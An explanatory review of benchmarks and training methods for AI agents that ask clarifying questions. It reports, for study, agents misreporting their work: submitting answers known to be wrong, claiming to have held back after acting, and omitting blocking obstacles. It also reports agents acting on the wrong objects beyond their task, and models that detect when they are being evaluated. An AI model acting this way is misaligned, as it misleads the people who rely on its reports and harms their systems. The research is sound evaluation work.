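An agent can decide whether a question is worth asking only if it has noticed that information is missing. Researchers have built several tests of whether agents notice this, mostly with programming and database tasks, because software can check the finished work automatically.

### How to build such a test

The tester takes a task that agents can already solve, removes an essential detail and gives the agent a way to ask for it. For the mailing task, she could delete the words "in the past twelve months" from the manager's full brief and keep them on a hidden answer sheet. A second program would play the manager and reveal the period only if the agent asked about it.

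She then compares three scores. The score with the full brief shows whether the agent can do the work. The score with the shortened brief and nobody to ask should be close to zero. A higher score would mean that the agent can guess the period or look it up. If both scores are as expected, the score with the shortened brief and someone to ask depends mainly on whether the agent notices the gap, asks about it and uses the answer.

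HiL-Bench, which Trinh and colleagues released in April 2026, follows this plan with 300 tasks. In half, the agent changes a real software project, and in the other half it answers a question by writing a database query. The team chose tasks that top models solved about 85% of the time with full information. Annotators then planted the 1,131 gaps, three to five per task, and every task went through five or six rounds of independent human review.

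Each gap had to be realistic, prevent a correct result and have one exact answer that appeared nowhere in the agent's environment. Reviewers rejected gaps that an experienced developer could fill by habit, such as how many times to retry a failed connection (usually three). A task also qualified only if reference models with nobody to ask passed it at most 5% of the time.

The agent asks questions through a tool, which uses a language model (Llama 3.3 70B) to compare each question with the hidden list of gaps. If the question targets one of the gaps, the agent gets the exact answer. Otherwise it gets "irrelevant question". The agent is told that a knowledgeable person is available and that it should ask about anything it can't settle from the environment.

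### Scoring the questions as well as the work

An agent could pass many of these tasks by asking about everything. To penalise that, Trinh and colleagues also score the questions, using a measure they call Ask-F1:

Precision = relevant questions ÷ all questions asked

Recall = gaps the agent asked about ÷ all gaps in the task

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose the mailing brief has four gaps, and the agent asks five questions, three of which each identify a different gap. Its precision is 60%, its recall is 75% and its Ask-F1 is 67%. An agent that needs 50 questions to find four gaps out of five has a recall of 80% but a precision of only 8%. Its Ask-F1 is 14.5%, well below the ordinary average of 44%, because Ask-F1 is a harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower number.

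Ask-F1 weights every gap equally, however much damage a wrong guess would do. It also discourages agents from combining questions, since a question that covers two gaps gets the answer to only one. One message that settled both would usually be better for a busy manager.

### Results on HiL-Bench

Trinh and colleagues counted a task as passed if the agent succeeded in at least one of three attempts.

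| Model | Passed with full information | Passed when it had to ask | Question precision | Gap recall | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Database queries** | | | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 54.3% | 61.2% | 57.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 35.6% | 59.2% | 44.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 54.3% | 22.7% | 32.1% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 55.3% | 14.0% | 22.3% |
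| **Software** | | | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 26.3% | 34.6% | 29.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 47.5% | 36.2% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 52.3% | 27.0% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 56.5% | 23.5% | 33.2% |

Every model lost more than half of its full-information score. The two GPT models mostly asked too few questions. A database task contained about four gaps, but they asked fewer than two questions per task on average, and a little over half of those were relevant. Gemini asked 6.6 questions per database task, but only about a third were relevant. Claude asked between four and five questions per task in both the database and software tasks, but only about half as many of its questions addressed a gap in the software tasks as in the database tasks.

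All four models did worse on software. Trinh and colleagues suggest that models know so much about general engineering practice that they always have a plausible default. By contrast, a phrase like "quick pit stops" in a database question has no usual definition, so it is easier to recognise that information is missing.

### How the models failed

Trinh and colleagues also used a language model to sort more than 3,600 failed runs by cause, and found a different pattern of causes for each model family.

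The GPT models tended to make a wrong assumption early and act on it confidently. When a request concerned mentorship badges, GPT-5.4 dropped the word "mentorship" and searched for any badge. In another task, the documentation said that the column "economic_resilience" did not exist in the live database, but the model built its query on that column anyway. Giving these models a way to ask questions made little difference to their failures, because they rarely detected a reason to ask.

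Claude Opus 4.6 explored for much longer than the other models, using two to five times as many tokens, but often never ran the decisive query. It was the only model that explicitly described a task as impossible, though it sometimes submitted an answer anyway. In 45% of the database failures where it pursued the wrong goal or made something up, it submitted its answer despite clear evidence that the answer was wrong.

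That 45% is nine of the 20 runs in which Claude had nobody to ask. When it could ask, it still submitted a known bad answer in eight of 20 runs, while GPT-5.3-Codex did so in 12 of 34. The behavior was therefore common in both model families, but the numbers are too small to rank them.

Gemini 3.1 Pro benefited most from having someone to ask, at least on database tasks. When it could not ask, 28 of its 50 failures in using the database tools came from never making the crucial call. When it could, only three of 17 did, and most of the remaining failures were queries with wrong details. There was no such improvement on software tasks.

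### Telling complete requests from incomplete ones

Every HiL-Bench task has gaps, so an agent that always assumed something was missing would be right every time. To find out whether agents can tell incomplete requests from complete ones, a test also needs complete requests, for which the agent should ask no questions.

*AMBIG-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) started from 500 reports of real software problems that human annotators had judged complete. GPT-4o rewrote each one as a short summary that left out much of the detail. In one experiment, agents received either the full report or the summary at random. A neutral prompt told them they could ask if anything was unclear, and a strongly worded one told them that asking was critical to success. The table shows how often the agents asked about a full report and how often they failed to ask about a summary.

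| Model | Needless questions, neutral prompt | Missed gaps, neutral prompt | Needless questions, strong prompt | Missed gaps, strong prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8% | 44% | 3% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0% | 81% | 36% | 10% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 0% | 97% | 6% | 66% |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 30% | 31% | 4% | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46% | 57% | 93% | 6% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

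Only Claude Sonnet 4 improved on both counts when the prompt pushed it to ask. Llama 3.1 started asking questions about nearly every request, complete or not. A test with only incomplete requests would count this as a success. DeepSeek-v2 asked less often as the prompt encouraged it more, and Qwen 3 Coder never asked. Vijayvargiya and colleagues counted only questions in the first three turns, so the experiment doesn't cover gaps that an agent would discover later.

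In another experiment, every model had to ask questions, which separated the ability to notice a gap from the ability to use the answers. Each model then solved significantly more of the shortened problems than it had without asking. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its full-information performance and Llama 3.1 reached 54%, so failing to notice missing information is not the only weakness. Some of the loss came from vague questions. Qwen 3 Coder also sometimes failed to use the answers, searching the code for the files to change after the user had already named them.

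*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) covers other reasons to stop besides missing information. It uses a program that generates pairs of tasks, identical except for one change to the request, the environment or the tools that makes it wrong to go ahead. The change may remove a necessary detail, make two records disagree, break a tool or reveal an unexpected risk. In one pair, a user wants a briefing based on the approved 2024 draft of a law, but in the altered version the official register gives 2025 as the approved year.

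An agent passes a pair only if it completes the sound task and, in the altered one, holds back and explicitly refuses or asks. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that chooses at random can expect at most 25%. The benchmark has 263 pairs in 42 simulated environments. Three people each reviewed a sample of 100 pairs and judged 94–98 of them well designed.

Liu and colleagues tested 17 models, which passed between 33.0% and 59.5% of the pairs. On average, the models handled 80.6% of the sound tasks correctly but only 59.1% of the altered ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 tied for first place. Gemini acted correctly on 90.5% of the sound tasks and stopped on 65.4% of the altered ones, while Opus acted correctly on 76.5% and stopped on 79.0%. Opus would therefore leave more legitimate work undone but make fewer unjustified changes.

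Models that were good at a task were no better at recognising when they should not do it. Those that completed the sound version of a pair were, if anything, slightly less likely to stop when given the altered version.

When the problem emerged only during the work, 74% of the failures involved an agent that carried on after a tool had already returned the relevant information. Agents also sometimes raised a problem too late. Seven models pointed out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other only after they had cancelled the flight and the user had lost the seat.

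In 17.8% of the altered tasks, agents held back from acting but didn't clearly tell the user. This does no immediate harm, but a manager might find on Friday morning that her mailing agent had neither archived the inactive customers nor left her a question. In another 2.6%, agents acted and then claimed to have held back, so a manager who believed them would have no reason to look for the damage.

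### Whether possible damage makes agents more careful

Under the ask-or-guess formula, an agent should ask more readily when a mistake would do more damage. UnderSpecBench, which Ji and colleagues published in July 2026, can be used to test directly whether agents do this. It contains 69 families of tasks in running software systems, such as deleting old branches of code or rolling back a release, each based on a documented incident, security flaw or tool behaviour.

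For each family, Ji and colleagues wrote 32 versions of the instruction, or 2,208 in total. The versions differ in how clearly they state the action (four levels), how precisely they identify its object (four levels) and whether the system they involve is contained or is shared or in production (two levels). The simulated environment and the correct action stay the same across all 32 versions. Five combinations of model and harness worked without approval prompts, and a program compared the state of the system before and after each run.

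When agents acted, they affected the wrong object or went further than the task required in 55.8–67.8% of runs. Agents often did nothing, so these were 27.0–46.3% of all runs. How precisely the instruction identified the object mattered most. When it named the object exactly, 67.9% of actions were correct and stayed within bounds, compared with 8.6% when the description was vaguest. Describing the action vaguely had a smaller effect, lowering the share from 50.9% to 29.4%. For the mailing task, this suggests that the manager should name the exact database even if she has time to add nothing else.

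Mentioning a shared or production system had almost no effect. Agents acted in 64.0% of those runs and in 65.5% of the runs on a contained system. Ji and colleagues point out that this comparison had only two levels, so it is weaker than the others. The cue was also only a change of wording, and a longer warning might have worked better. But Liu and colleagues found something similar with a different design. Their agents stopped correctly in 58.5% of the altered tasks that would have changed something and in 61.8% of those that only called for information. Neither result suggests that these agents considered the size of the possible loss when deciding whether to go ahead.

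Agents asked more often as the object became vaguer, but making the action vaguer didn't have the same effect. For example, Claude Code with Haiku 4.5 asked in 63.1% of runs at the second-vaguest level of action and in 49.6% at the vaguest. Ji and colleagues explain that an agent that sees several candidate objects can ask which one the user means, but it has no question that specific to ask when the action is vague.

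Agents asked in 1.7% of runs (DeepSeek-v4) to 44.5% (Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code). DeepSeek-v4 acted in 83% of its runs, which gave it the most safe successes (36.8%) and the most actions on a wrong object (31.8%). A test that counted only finished tasks would have ranked it first. The rate of asking also varied with the harness. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's Codex and 10.5% in another harness, OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier by offering a dedicated tool for it, but they didn't test this.

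### How well the scores carry over to real work

People planted the gaps in HiL-Bench, and language models created those in *Ambig-SWE* and *AgentAbstain*. *Ambig-SWE* compares its summaries with real problem reports that annotators had found incomplete. The real reports contained more code, error messages and steps for reproducing the fault. This could make real gaps less harmful, because the agent has more clues. It could also make them harder to notice, because a report full of technical detail looks complete. The main experiment couldn't use real incomplete reports because there were no verified full versions to compare them with.

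HiL-Bench also puts several gaps in each task, and an agent fails if it misses any of them. If an agent has a 61% chance of finding each gap, as Claude Opus 4.6 roughly did on the database tasks, it will find all four gaps in a task in about 14% of attempts (0.61⁴), assuming the gaps are independent. Over three attempts, it would succeed at least once on about 36% of tasks, which is close to Claude's actual 39.3%. Claude's low pass rate therefore doesn't mean that it would fail most requests with a single gap. The pass rate also doesn't measure how many requests at work contain a gap that matters.

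The simulated people also differ from real ones. They reply at once, and in HiL-Bench the person can supply every piece of information that was deliberately left out. A real manager may be asleep, or may not have decided what "inactive" should mean. Vijayvargiya and colleagues had their simulated user reply "I don't have that information" when the full report didn't contain the answer, but they acknowledge that it may still have been more cooperative than real users.

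In other respects the simulated person in HiL-Bench is harder to deal with than a colleague. A sensible question counts as irrelevant if it concerns something outside the list. The model behind the tool also misses some relevant questions, recognising only 91% of them in a check against human judgements. If such errors were independent, an agent that asked one good question about each of four gaps would get all four answers about 69% of the time (0.91⁴). It could rephrase a rejected question, but some agents may accept the reply "irrelevant question" and stop asking about that gap.

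A more serious limitation for anyone choosing an agent is that HiL-Bench gives no credit for good guesses, because its reviewers removed every gap that a competent developer could fill. Such gaps are common at work. *Ambig-SWE* and *AgentAbstain* include complete tasks, which reveal some needless questions but have no gaps to fill. A high score on these tests therefore shows that an agent asks when it has to, but is much weaker evidence that it infers missing details when possible. The benign gaps that Pu and colleagues labelled in their benchmark come closer to testing that.

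### Results for newer models

*AgentAbstain* tested models as recent as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and the other papers mostly tested older ones. But the public leaderboard for the benchmark by Trinh and colleagues includes models from late 2026, which do far better. In early December, Muse Wonder 1.0 led with 79.7%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.3%. GPT-6 Astra scored 65.3% and GPT-5.4 scored 9.7%. The leaderboard doesn't label these scores, but they are consistent with the percentage of the 300 tasks that each model passed. Several older models score higher on the leaderboard than in the paper (38.3% instead of 24% for Claude Opus 4.6), so the new results are comparable only with others on the leaderboard.

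Newer models haven't always scored higher on HiL-Bench. Claude Opus 4.8 scored slightly lower than the two versions before it, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored lower than GPT-5.5. Strong programming skills still don't guarantee a high score. According to Scale Labs, which runs the leaderboard, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2, a related software test with full task descriptions, but scored 57.0% on HiL-Bench.

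Some of the improvement may not reflect better judgement about when to ask. Two hundred of the tasks are public, and developers can train models on similar tasks, as Trinh and colleagues did with a smaller model. The check that the tasks could not be passed without asking also relied on older models, and newer ones may be able to infer some of the answers. Scale Labs keeps another 100 tasks private, and comparing scores on the public and private tasks would help show how much of the gain carries over to unseen tasks.

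A model that detects a test may also ask more questions than it would in real use. Mowshowitz (2026), reviewing OpenAI's November 2026 models in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the company's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting when it was being evaluated.

In two tests, the same models failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. HiL-Bench doesn't measure this kind of omission. The models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of the company's other tests of whether models behave as intended, and OpenAI says that extra instructions in Codex substantially reduce the omissions.

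Failing to mention an obstacle is different from failing to ask a question, but both leave the principal unaware that information is missing. If the mailing agent can't open this month's purchase records and uses last month's without saying so, the manager won't know to send the right file, even though it would take her only a minute.

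## Building and training agents that ask

Agents guess too often, and this seems to be partly because training has rewarded them for finishing tasks. Developers can change what they reward, or they can leave the model unchanged and add a system around it that checks for gaps in the instructions.

### Why ordinary training favours guessing

After a language model has learned from a large body of text, developers usually train it further on human preferences. Raters read a conversation and rank several possible next replies. They can judge a complete answer immediately, but the benefit of a question depends on the user's reply and how the model uses it, which raters don't see. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspect that raters therefore prefer complete answers, even presumptuous ones, to questions.

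They call this speculation, but one of their experiments gives it some indirect support. They had a reward model, a program trained to predict raters' preferences, rank clarifying questions. Training on its rankings improved the answers of one small model and made little difference to two others. So ratings of single replies seem a poor guide to which questions are useful, although this doesn't prove that such ratings cause models to guess.

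Agents also learn from tasks with automatic tests, such as repairing a program until it passes. Trinh and colleagues point out that the usual benchmarks supply complete instructions and score only the result, so an agent that guesses a missing requirement correctly scores as well as one that asked. Suppose a training task omits a detail and nobody is there to answer questions. If a guess is right 20% of the time, training pushes the agent towards guessing, because asking never passes.

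An agent may not ask for clarification even when someone is available to answer. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, trained a small model on questions about financial tables, with a simulated user ready to reply. They first fine-tuned it on about 1,300 example conversations that included clarifying questions, but it still never asked any. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score. When the score depended only on the final answer, the model asked for clarification on 8.7% of the ambiguous questions.

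### Scoring a reply by what happens next

Zhang and colleagues propose that raters continue the conversation before they judge the model's opening replies. Each rater answers the model's question, sees the final result, and prefers the opening reply that led to what they wanted.

Suppose three managers send the same request to remove inactive customers, but each means something different by "inactive". A question that separates the three meanings ranks higher than a direct guess because it can satisfy all three managers, while the guess satisfies only one. A vague question like "Could you tell me more?" might leave the model with the same guess as before, so asking it would be no better than answering directly. Ranking the direct answer higher in such ties discourages needless questions.

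The experiments simulated raters using real search queries and the answers that different people considered correct. The scores below, out of 100, measure how well the model's answers matched the expected ones.

| Training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers at once | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, trained on single-reply preferences | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, trained on later outcomes | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
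| Chooses whether to ask, trained on later outcomes | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

Judging questions by their outcome clearly produced better questions, but it did less to improve decisions about whether to ask. The models in the last row asked clarifying questions for 56–61% of the queries and kept only about a third of the improvement. Llama 2's choice to ask or answer matched human labels of ambiguity 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choice.

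Some of the improvement may also come from the simulated user, which had seen the expected answer. Zhang and colleagues discarded replies that contained the answer, but the remaining replies could still have included hints. Asking raised Llama 2's score from 25.4 to 38.3 even on unambiguous queries, which had nothing to clarify. The researchers conclude that questions can help a model recover the right answer in general, but hints could also have contributed to this gain.

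*CollabLLM* (2025) extends the approach from one exchange to many. It simulates how the conversation might continue after each possible reply, scores those continuations against the user's overall goal, and trains the model to prefer replies whose continuations score higher. Training can then reward a question that helps only several turns later, as long as the simulated user behaves enough like a real one.

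### Adding a separate gap detector

Many companies use models that they can't retrain, so the easiest thing for them to change is the instructions. But telling a model to ask tends to change how often it asks more than how well it chooses when to ask. In the tests by Vijayvargiya and colleagues, strong wording made one model ask about nearly every request. Li and colleagues saw a similar problem in their small model before training. When it was free to choose, it asked for clarification on 41% of the clear questions and 33% of the ambiguous ones. When the instructions made it always ask first, its answers were worse than when it never asked.

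Another approach uses a second agent to notice gaps. Edwards and Schuster (2026), in *Ask or Assume?*, tested this on software repair tasks with details removed. One agent looked for missing information while another did the repair, both using Claude Sonnet 4.5. The pair solved 69.4% of the tasks, compared with 61.2% for a single agent doing both jobs. One plausible reason is that an agent busy with a repair pays less attention to what the request omits.

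*When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), an article about the June revision of the paper, reports that the agent solved 54.8% of the tasks without any way to ask and 70.4% with the full description. The pair solved 69.4%, recovering nearly all of the loss. It asked in 68.8% of the tasks, about three questions each time. In the rest, it did about as well as an agent that couldn't ask, which suggests that it was right not to bother the user. With another model, Kimi K2.6, the pair had the same success rate but asked in 87% of the tasks and averaged nearly nine questions, a difference a manager would notice.

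The advantage was much smaller in a later comparison. *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 419 incomplete programming requests and 80 complete ones, with a limit of five questions per request. The table shows averages for four models, with precision, recall and F1 calculated as in Ask-F1.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to ask or write code | 41.6% | 19.3% | 25.3% |
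| Second agent that looks for gaps | 33.0% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Asking when trial programs disagree | 16.6% | 28.3% | 20.4% |
| CONTRA | 45.4% | 38.0% | 41.2% |

The second agent found more of the gaps, but a larger share of its questions were unhelpful. The third method writes several programs from the same request and asks a question if they behave differently. It has low precision because a mistake in one program can also make them behave differently.

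CONTRA lists as many questions as it can and removes those that the request already answers. For each remaining question, it generates two plausible answers, writes three programs for each answer, and runs all six on the same inputs. It keeps the question only if the two answers lead to different results, and a result counts only if at least two of the three programs for that answer agree on it. For the mailing task, this would be like running the search with and without refunded purchases and dropping the question if both lists were the same.

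When told to list many candidate questions, the models came up with most of the right ones, but they had more trouble picking them out. Even CONTRA missed 62% of the gaps, and writing six programs to test one question makes sense only when programs are quick to write and safe to run.

### Separating two kinds of doubt

The mailing agent might be unsure which customers count as inactive, or it might know exactly what the manager wants but be unsure whether its database query will work. Only the first doubt calls for a clarifying question, but a single confidence score doesn't distinguish the two.

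In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) has the agent report two numbers at every step. The first is its confidence in the next action. The second is its rating of how incomplete the request is, from 0 (everything specified) to 1 (critical details missing). The agent must ask if this rating is 0.5 or above. Matsnev tested this with five models on simulated shopping and household tasks, half of which were missing details. On average, the F1 score for detecting incomplete tasks (on a scale from 0 to 1) was about 0.28 higher than with a single confidence score.

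The averages combine very different results across models and kinds of task. GPT-5.1 asked about only 10.5% of the incomplete shopping tasks, but 48.4% of the household ones. Raising the threshold to 0.75 nearly stopped GPT-5.1 from asking about household tasks, but made DeepSeek's questions considerably more accurate. A company would have to set the threshold separately for each model and kind of task. A fixed threshold also doesn't account for how much harm a wrong guess would do.

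The extra reporting also slightly lowered average task success across all the benchmarks, from 28.6% with a simple confidence score to 27.0% with the two signals. In some failed runs, the agent spent much of its reasoning on whether the request was complete and little on the task. The action scores were also too high, with GPT-5.1's confidence exceeding its success rate on every benchmark.

### Conformal prediction

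*Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) describes KnowNo, a system for robots that take instructions in ordinary language. A language model proposes several possible actions, and a statistical method called conformal prediction narrows them down without relying on the model's confidence being accurate. If only one action is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks for help.

The cut-off comes from past cases with known answers. Suppose the manager's company has 99 old requests, each with its correct reading recorded. The agent gives each possible reading of each request a probability, and the company notes the probability of the correct one. To keep the correct reading 90% of the time, the company sorts these 99 probabilities from highest to lowest and uses the 90th as the cut-off, because 0.9 × (99 + 1) = 90. If the 90th is 0.15, then for new requests the agent keeps every reading with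 a probability of at least 0.15.

If the agent rates the three readings of "inactive" at 80%, 12% and 8%, only the first remains, so the agent proceeds. If it rates them at 55%, 35% and 10%, two remain, so it asks.

The method guarantees that, on average, the correct reading will be among those kept in at least 90% of new requests. This holds even if the probabilities are badly calibrated. A poor model needs a lower cut-off, which keeps more readings, so the agent asks more questions.

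The guarantee depends on new requests coming from the same mix as the old ones. If the company switches to a new mailing tool, the old cut-off may no longer work. The correct reading also has to be among the options the model proposed. Finally, the guarantee applies to the average across all requests, so the agent could meet the 90% target while keeping the right reading in 95% of routine requests but in a much smaller share of deletion requests. The company could reduce that risk by collecting past deletion requests separately and setting a stricter target for them, if it has enough.

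### Rewarding each useful question

Reinforcement learning can also reward questions directly. Trinh and colleagues tried this with Qwen3 32B, a mid-sized open model, on their own HiL-Bench tasks. The model earned 0.3 for a question that targeted a planted gap and lost 0.1 for an irrelevant or repeated question. At the end, it also received a reward equal to the share of gaps it had asked about.

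An agent that asks five questions and finds three gaps out of four scores 3 × 0.3 − 2 × 0.1 + 0.75, or 1.45. One that asks 50 questions and finds four gaps out of five scores −2.6, and one that asks nothing scores zero.

The model learned from 120 tasks in one field, either databases or software, and Trinh and colleagues tested it on 30 other tasks in each field. Precision and recall improved, and so did the share of tasks passed, even though the reward included nothing for finishing the task. Asking better questions was apparently enough to make success more likely, which is to be expected when an agent can hardly pass the tasks without asking.

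These rewards can still encourage over-asking. In a task with four gaps, finding one earns 0.3 plus a quarter of the final reward, or 0.55 in all. A question therefore raises the expected reward if it has more than about a 15% chance of being relevant (0.1 ÷ 0.65). An agent could gain reward overall while asking four useless questions for every useful one, which a busy manager wouldn't tolerate. An agent whose early questions are nearly always irrelevant has an incentive to stop asking, because each further irrelevant question lowers its score. Every training task also contained gaps, so the model had no practice at carrying out a complete request without asking questions.

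### Measuring what an answer contributed

A fixed reward for relevance requires a list of planted gaps. Li and colleagues instead measure how much the user's reply helps, in a method they call CIGAsk. They take a frozen copy of the model, which doesn't change during training, and compare how likely it is to produce the correct answer with and without the reply:

Information gain = log P(correct answer | conversation with the reply) − log P(correct answer | conversation without it)

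Li and colleagues call this gain counterfactual because the second term describes a conversation in which the user never replied. In one of their examples, someone asks for a company's "operating loss carryforward", and the table lists figures for 2018 and 2019. The user answers "Which period are you asking about?" with the year, but answers "Could you provide more context?" by repeating the request. Suppose the correct figure has a probability of 20% without a reply and 80% once the year is given. The gain is log 4, or about 1.39, which they multiply by 0.3 to get a reward of 0.42. If the vague question leaves the probability at 20%, its reward is 0.

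The information-gain reward applies only to questions the model asks, so a second reward covers the decision to ask. The model gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous request. It loses 0.3 for answering an ambiguous request without asking or for asking about a clear one. It gets nothing for answering a clear request without asking. The table shows the effect of adding each of these rewards to a reward for the final answer. The last column gives answer scores from 0 to 1.

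| Added reward | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.7% | 3.5% | 0.683 |
| Information gain | 17.1% | 3.6% | 0.736 |
| Reward for the decision to ask | 76.3% | 16.7% | 0.744 |
| Both | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.795 |

The reward for deciding whether to ask did the most to make the model ask, and the reward for information gain made its questions more useful. Without the first reward, the model also sometimes answered its own question or restated the request without asking anything.

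The model asked needless questions on 26% of clear requests, which were far more common than ambiguous ones. If 16% of 1,000 requests are ambiguous, as in this dataset, the model would ask about 140 ambiguous requests and 218 clear ones, so about six in ten of its questions would be unnecessary. The reward helps to explain this. Counting only the reward for the decision whether to ask, asking has the higher expected reward whenever the chance of ambiguity is above one in three, and the other rewards can lower that threshold. A larger penalty for needless questions would make the model ask less often, but it would probably miss more gaps.

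The scoring model matters too. When Li and colleagues let the model under training score its own questions, it asked about only 23.3% of the ambiguous requests and its answer score fell to 0.607. They think the scores shift as the model changes, which makes them unreliable. However, Deng and colleagues also used the model under training as the scorer, and their reward rose steadily, so a frozen copy may not always be necessary.

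Deng and colleagues trained their small model, which writes questions for other agents, in a version of tau-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. The reward depends on how much the exchange raises the probability of the user's full goal, so staying silent earns zero and a distracting question can earn a negative reward.

An agent can easily exploit this reward if the simulated user is too helpful, because a vague question like "Can you say more?" then draws out every detail and scores well. Deng and colleagues therefore trained with a strict simulator that gave details only in response to specific, relevant questions. The small model's average number of interventions per task fell from 4.2 before training to 1.3 afterwards. In a separate experiment that forced the agent to ask different numbers of questions, success peaked at a moderate number and then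 levelled off or fell, perhaps because the extra conversation distracted the agent.

### What carries over to new tasks

A company wants an agent that asks good questions about the company's own work, which probably differs from the training tasks. The evidence that this skill transfers is encouraging but thin. When Trinh and colleagues trained their model only on databases, it also asked better questions about software, and training it only on software improved its questions about databases. The gains were smaller than within one field. They think the model learned a general skill, but both sets of tasks used the same harness, simulated person and method of planting gaps, so it may have learned something about the benchmark too.

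Deng and colleagues trained on shop tasks and tested on both shop and airline tasks. Across five agents, success rose by an average of 1.4 percentage points on shop tasks and 5.4 on airline tasks. The airline test had only 50 tasks, so its gain amounts to an average of fewer than three more tasks completed per agent.

Deng and colleagues also trained a version that was rewarded according to another language model's grade of each question's quality. With one of the agents, this version matched the information-gain version on the shop tasks, at 18.3%, but scored only 8.0% on the airline tasks. The information-gain version scored 17.3% there, and the agent scored 14.3% without any questions. A grader can apparently reward questions that sound good but don't help.

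Li and colleagues say their method transfers between datasets, but they retrained the model on each one, so only the training procedure carried over. They also tested the trained model on two sets of general-knowledge questions it hadn't seen. It answered about as well as before and asked for clarification in 5.6% and 9.4% of cases, which they consider suitably restrained. The second figure may be too low. It comes from NQ-Open, a collection of real search queries, and according to Zhang and colleagues, annotators judged about 56% of those ambiguous.

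### What Anthropic says about its training

Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask by constructing ambiguous scenarios and reinforcing the choice to pause rather than assume. It also trains Claude on its constitution, which favours "raising concerns, seeking clarification, or declining to proceed" over acting on assumptions. The company wants Claude to look up what it can and to ask about preferences or intentions that only the user can settle. It thinks getting agents to pursue what users really want is one of the harder unsolved problems in building them.

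As evidence that the training worked, Anthropic reports that Claude checks in about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones, while users interrupt it only slightly more. That fits an agent that asks more when more is unclear. But complex tasks also offer more occasions to stop, and Anthropic doesn't compare Claude with a version that lacked the training. It also doesn't say how often the training scenarios included complete requests, where Claude should proceed without asking. The model trained on HiL-Bench never practiced on requests like these.

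## Choosing what to ask and at what point in the task

An agent that has learned to ask still has to choose which questions to ask and when. The mailing agent could ask the manager about refunds, shared addresses, wholesale buyers, the right database or the format of its report. She will probably answer only a few questions before losing patience, and her answers help less once the agent has started archiving.

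### Which missing details matter most

*Asking What Matters* (Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, 2026) examined 112 software problem reports that experts had judged badly incomplete, and sorted the missing details into six categories. GPT-5 then rewrote fuller reports to leave out one to three of these categories. An agent solved 23.7% of a sample of 700 shortened reports, compared with 43.8% when it had the full versions.

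The researchers compared the categories using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. Suppose the mailing agent succeeds 10% of the time if it knows neither the twelve-month period nor the right database, 20% if it knows only the period, 50% if it knows only the database, and 90% if it knows both. The period adds 10 points if the agent learns it first and 40 if it learns it second, so its Shapley value is the average, 25 points. The database adds 40 points if learned first and 70 if learned second, so its value is 55. The two values add up to the full 80-point improvement.

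The second column below shows each category's share of the total in the software experiment. The other columns show how two models distributed their questions.

| Missing detail | Share of total importance | GPT-5's questions | CLARITI's questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error information | 34% | 10% | 26% |
| How to implement the repair | 18% | 16% | 12% |
| Software version and settings | 16% | 20% | 16% |
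| Steps to reproduce the fault | 14% | 30% | 20% |
| Expected behaviour | 11% | 22% | 17% |
| Outside documents | 7% | 2% | 6% |

Error information came first, perhaps because an error message often points to the faulty file. How the software should behave, a more abstract goal, came fifth. The margins of error overlap, so this order is only a trend. The order may also differ for other kinds of work, since a fault report already implies much of the goal.

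A question about an important detail is useless if the user can't answer it. Vijayvargiya and colleagues counted a question as answerable if the full report contained the answer, and only 37% of GPT-5's questions qualified. Users could typically supply an error message, a version number or command output, but they usually couldn't describe the program's internal workings or say which version would be best.

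CLARITI is a small model that the team trained to ask better questions. Its reward gave equal weight to whether a question was unanswered by the report, specific to the report, answerable by the user, and about an important category. On 250 tasks, the repair agent succeeded 22.4% of the time without questions and 41.6% with the full report. It succeeded 36.8% of the time with CLARITI's questions and 35.6% with GPT-5's, a difference of three tasks. But CLARITI asked an average of 3.0 questions, while GPT-5 asked 5.1. When the team removed the reward for answerable questions, success fell to 24.4%, close to the 22.4% achieved without questions.

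Agents may also overlook concrete details before writing code. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) compared the work of three coding agents with lists of points they should have established first. All three covered the intent and scope of the request best. OpenAI's Codex covered only about 42% of the points about code structure and the meaning of data. An agent can settle many of these points by reading the code instead of asking.

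### Facts that change the plan

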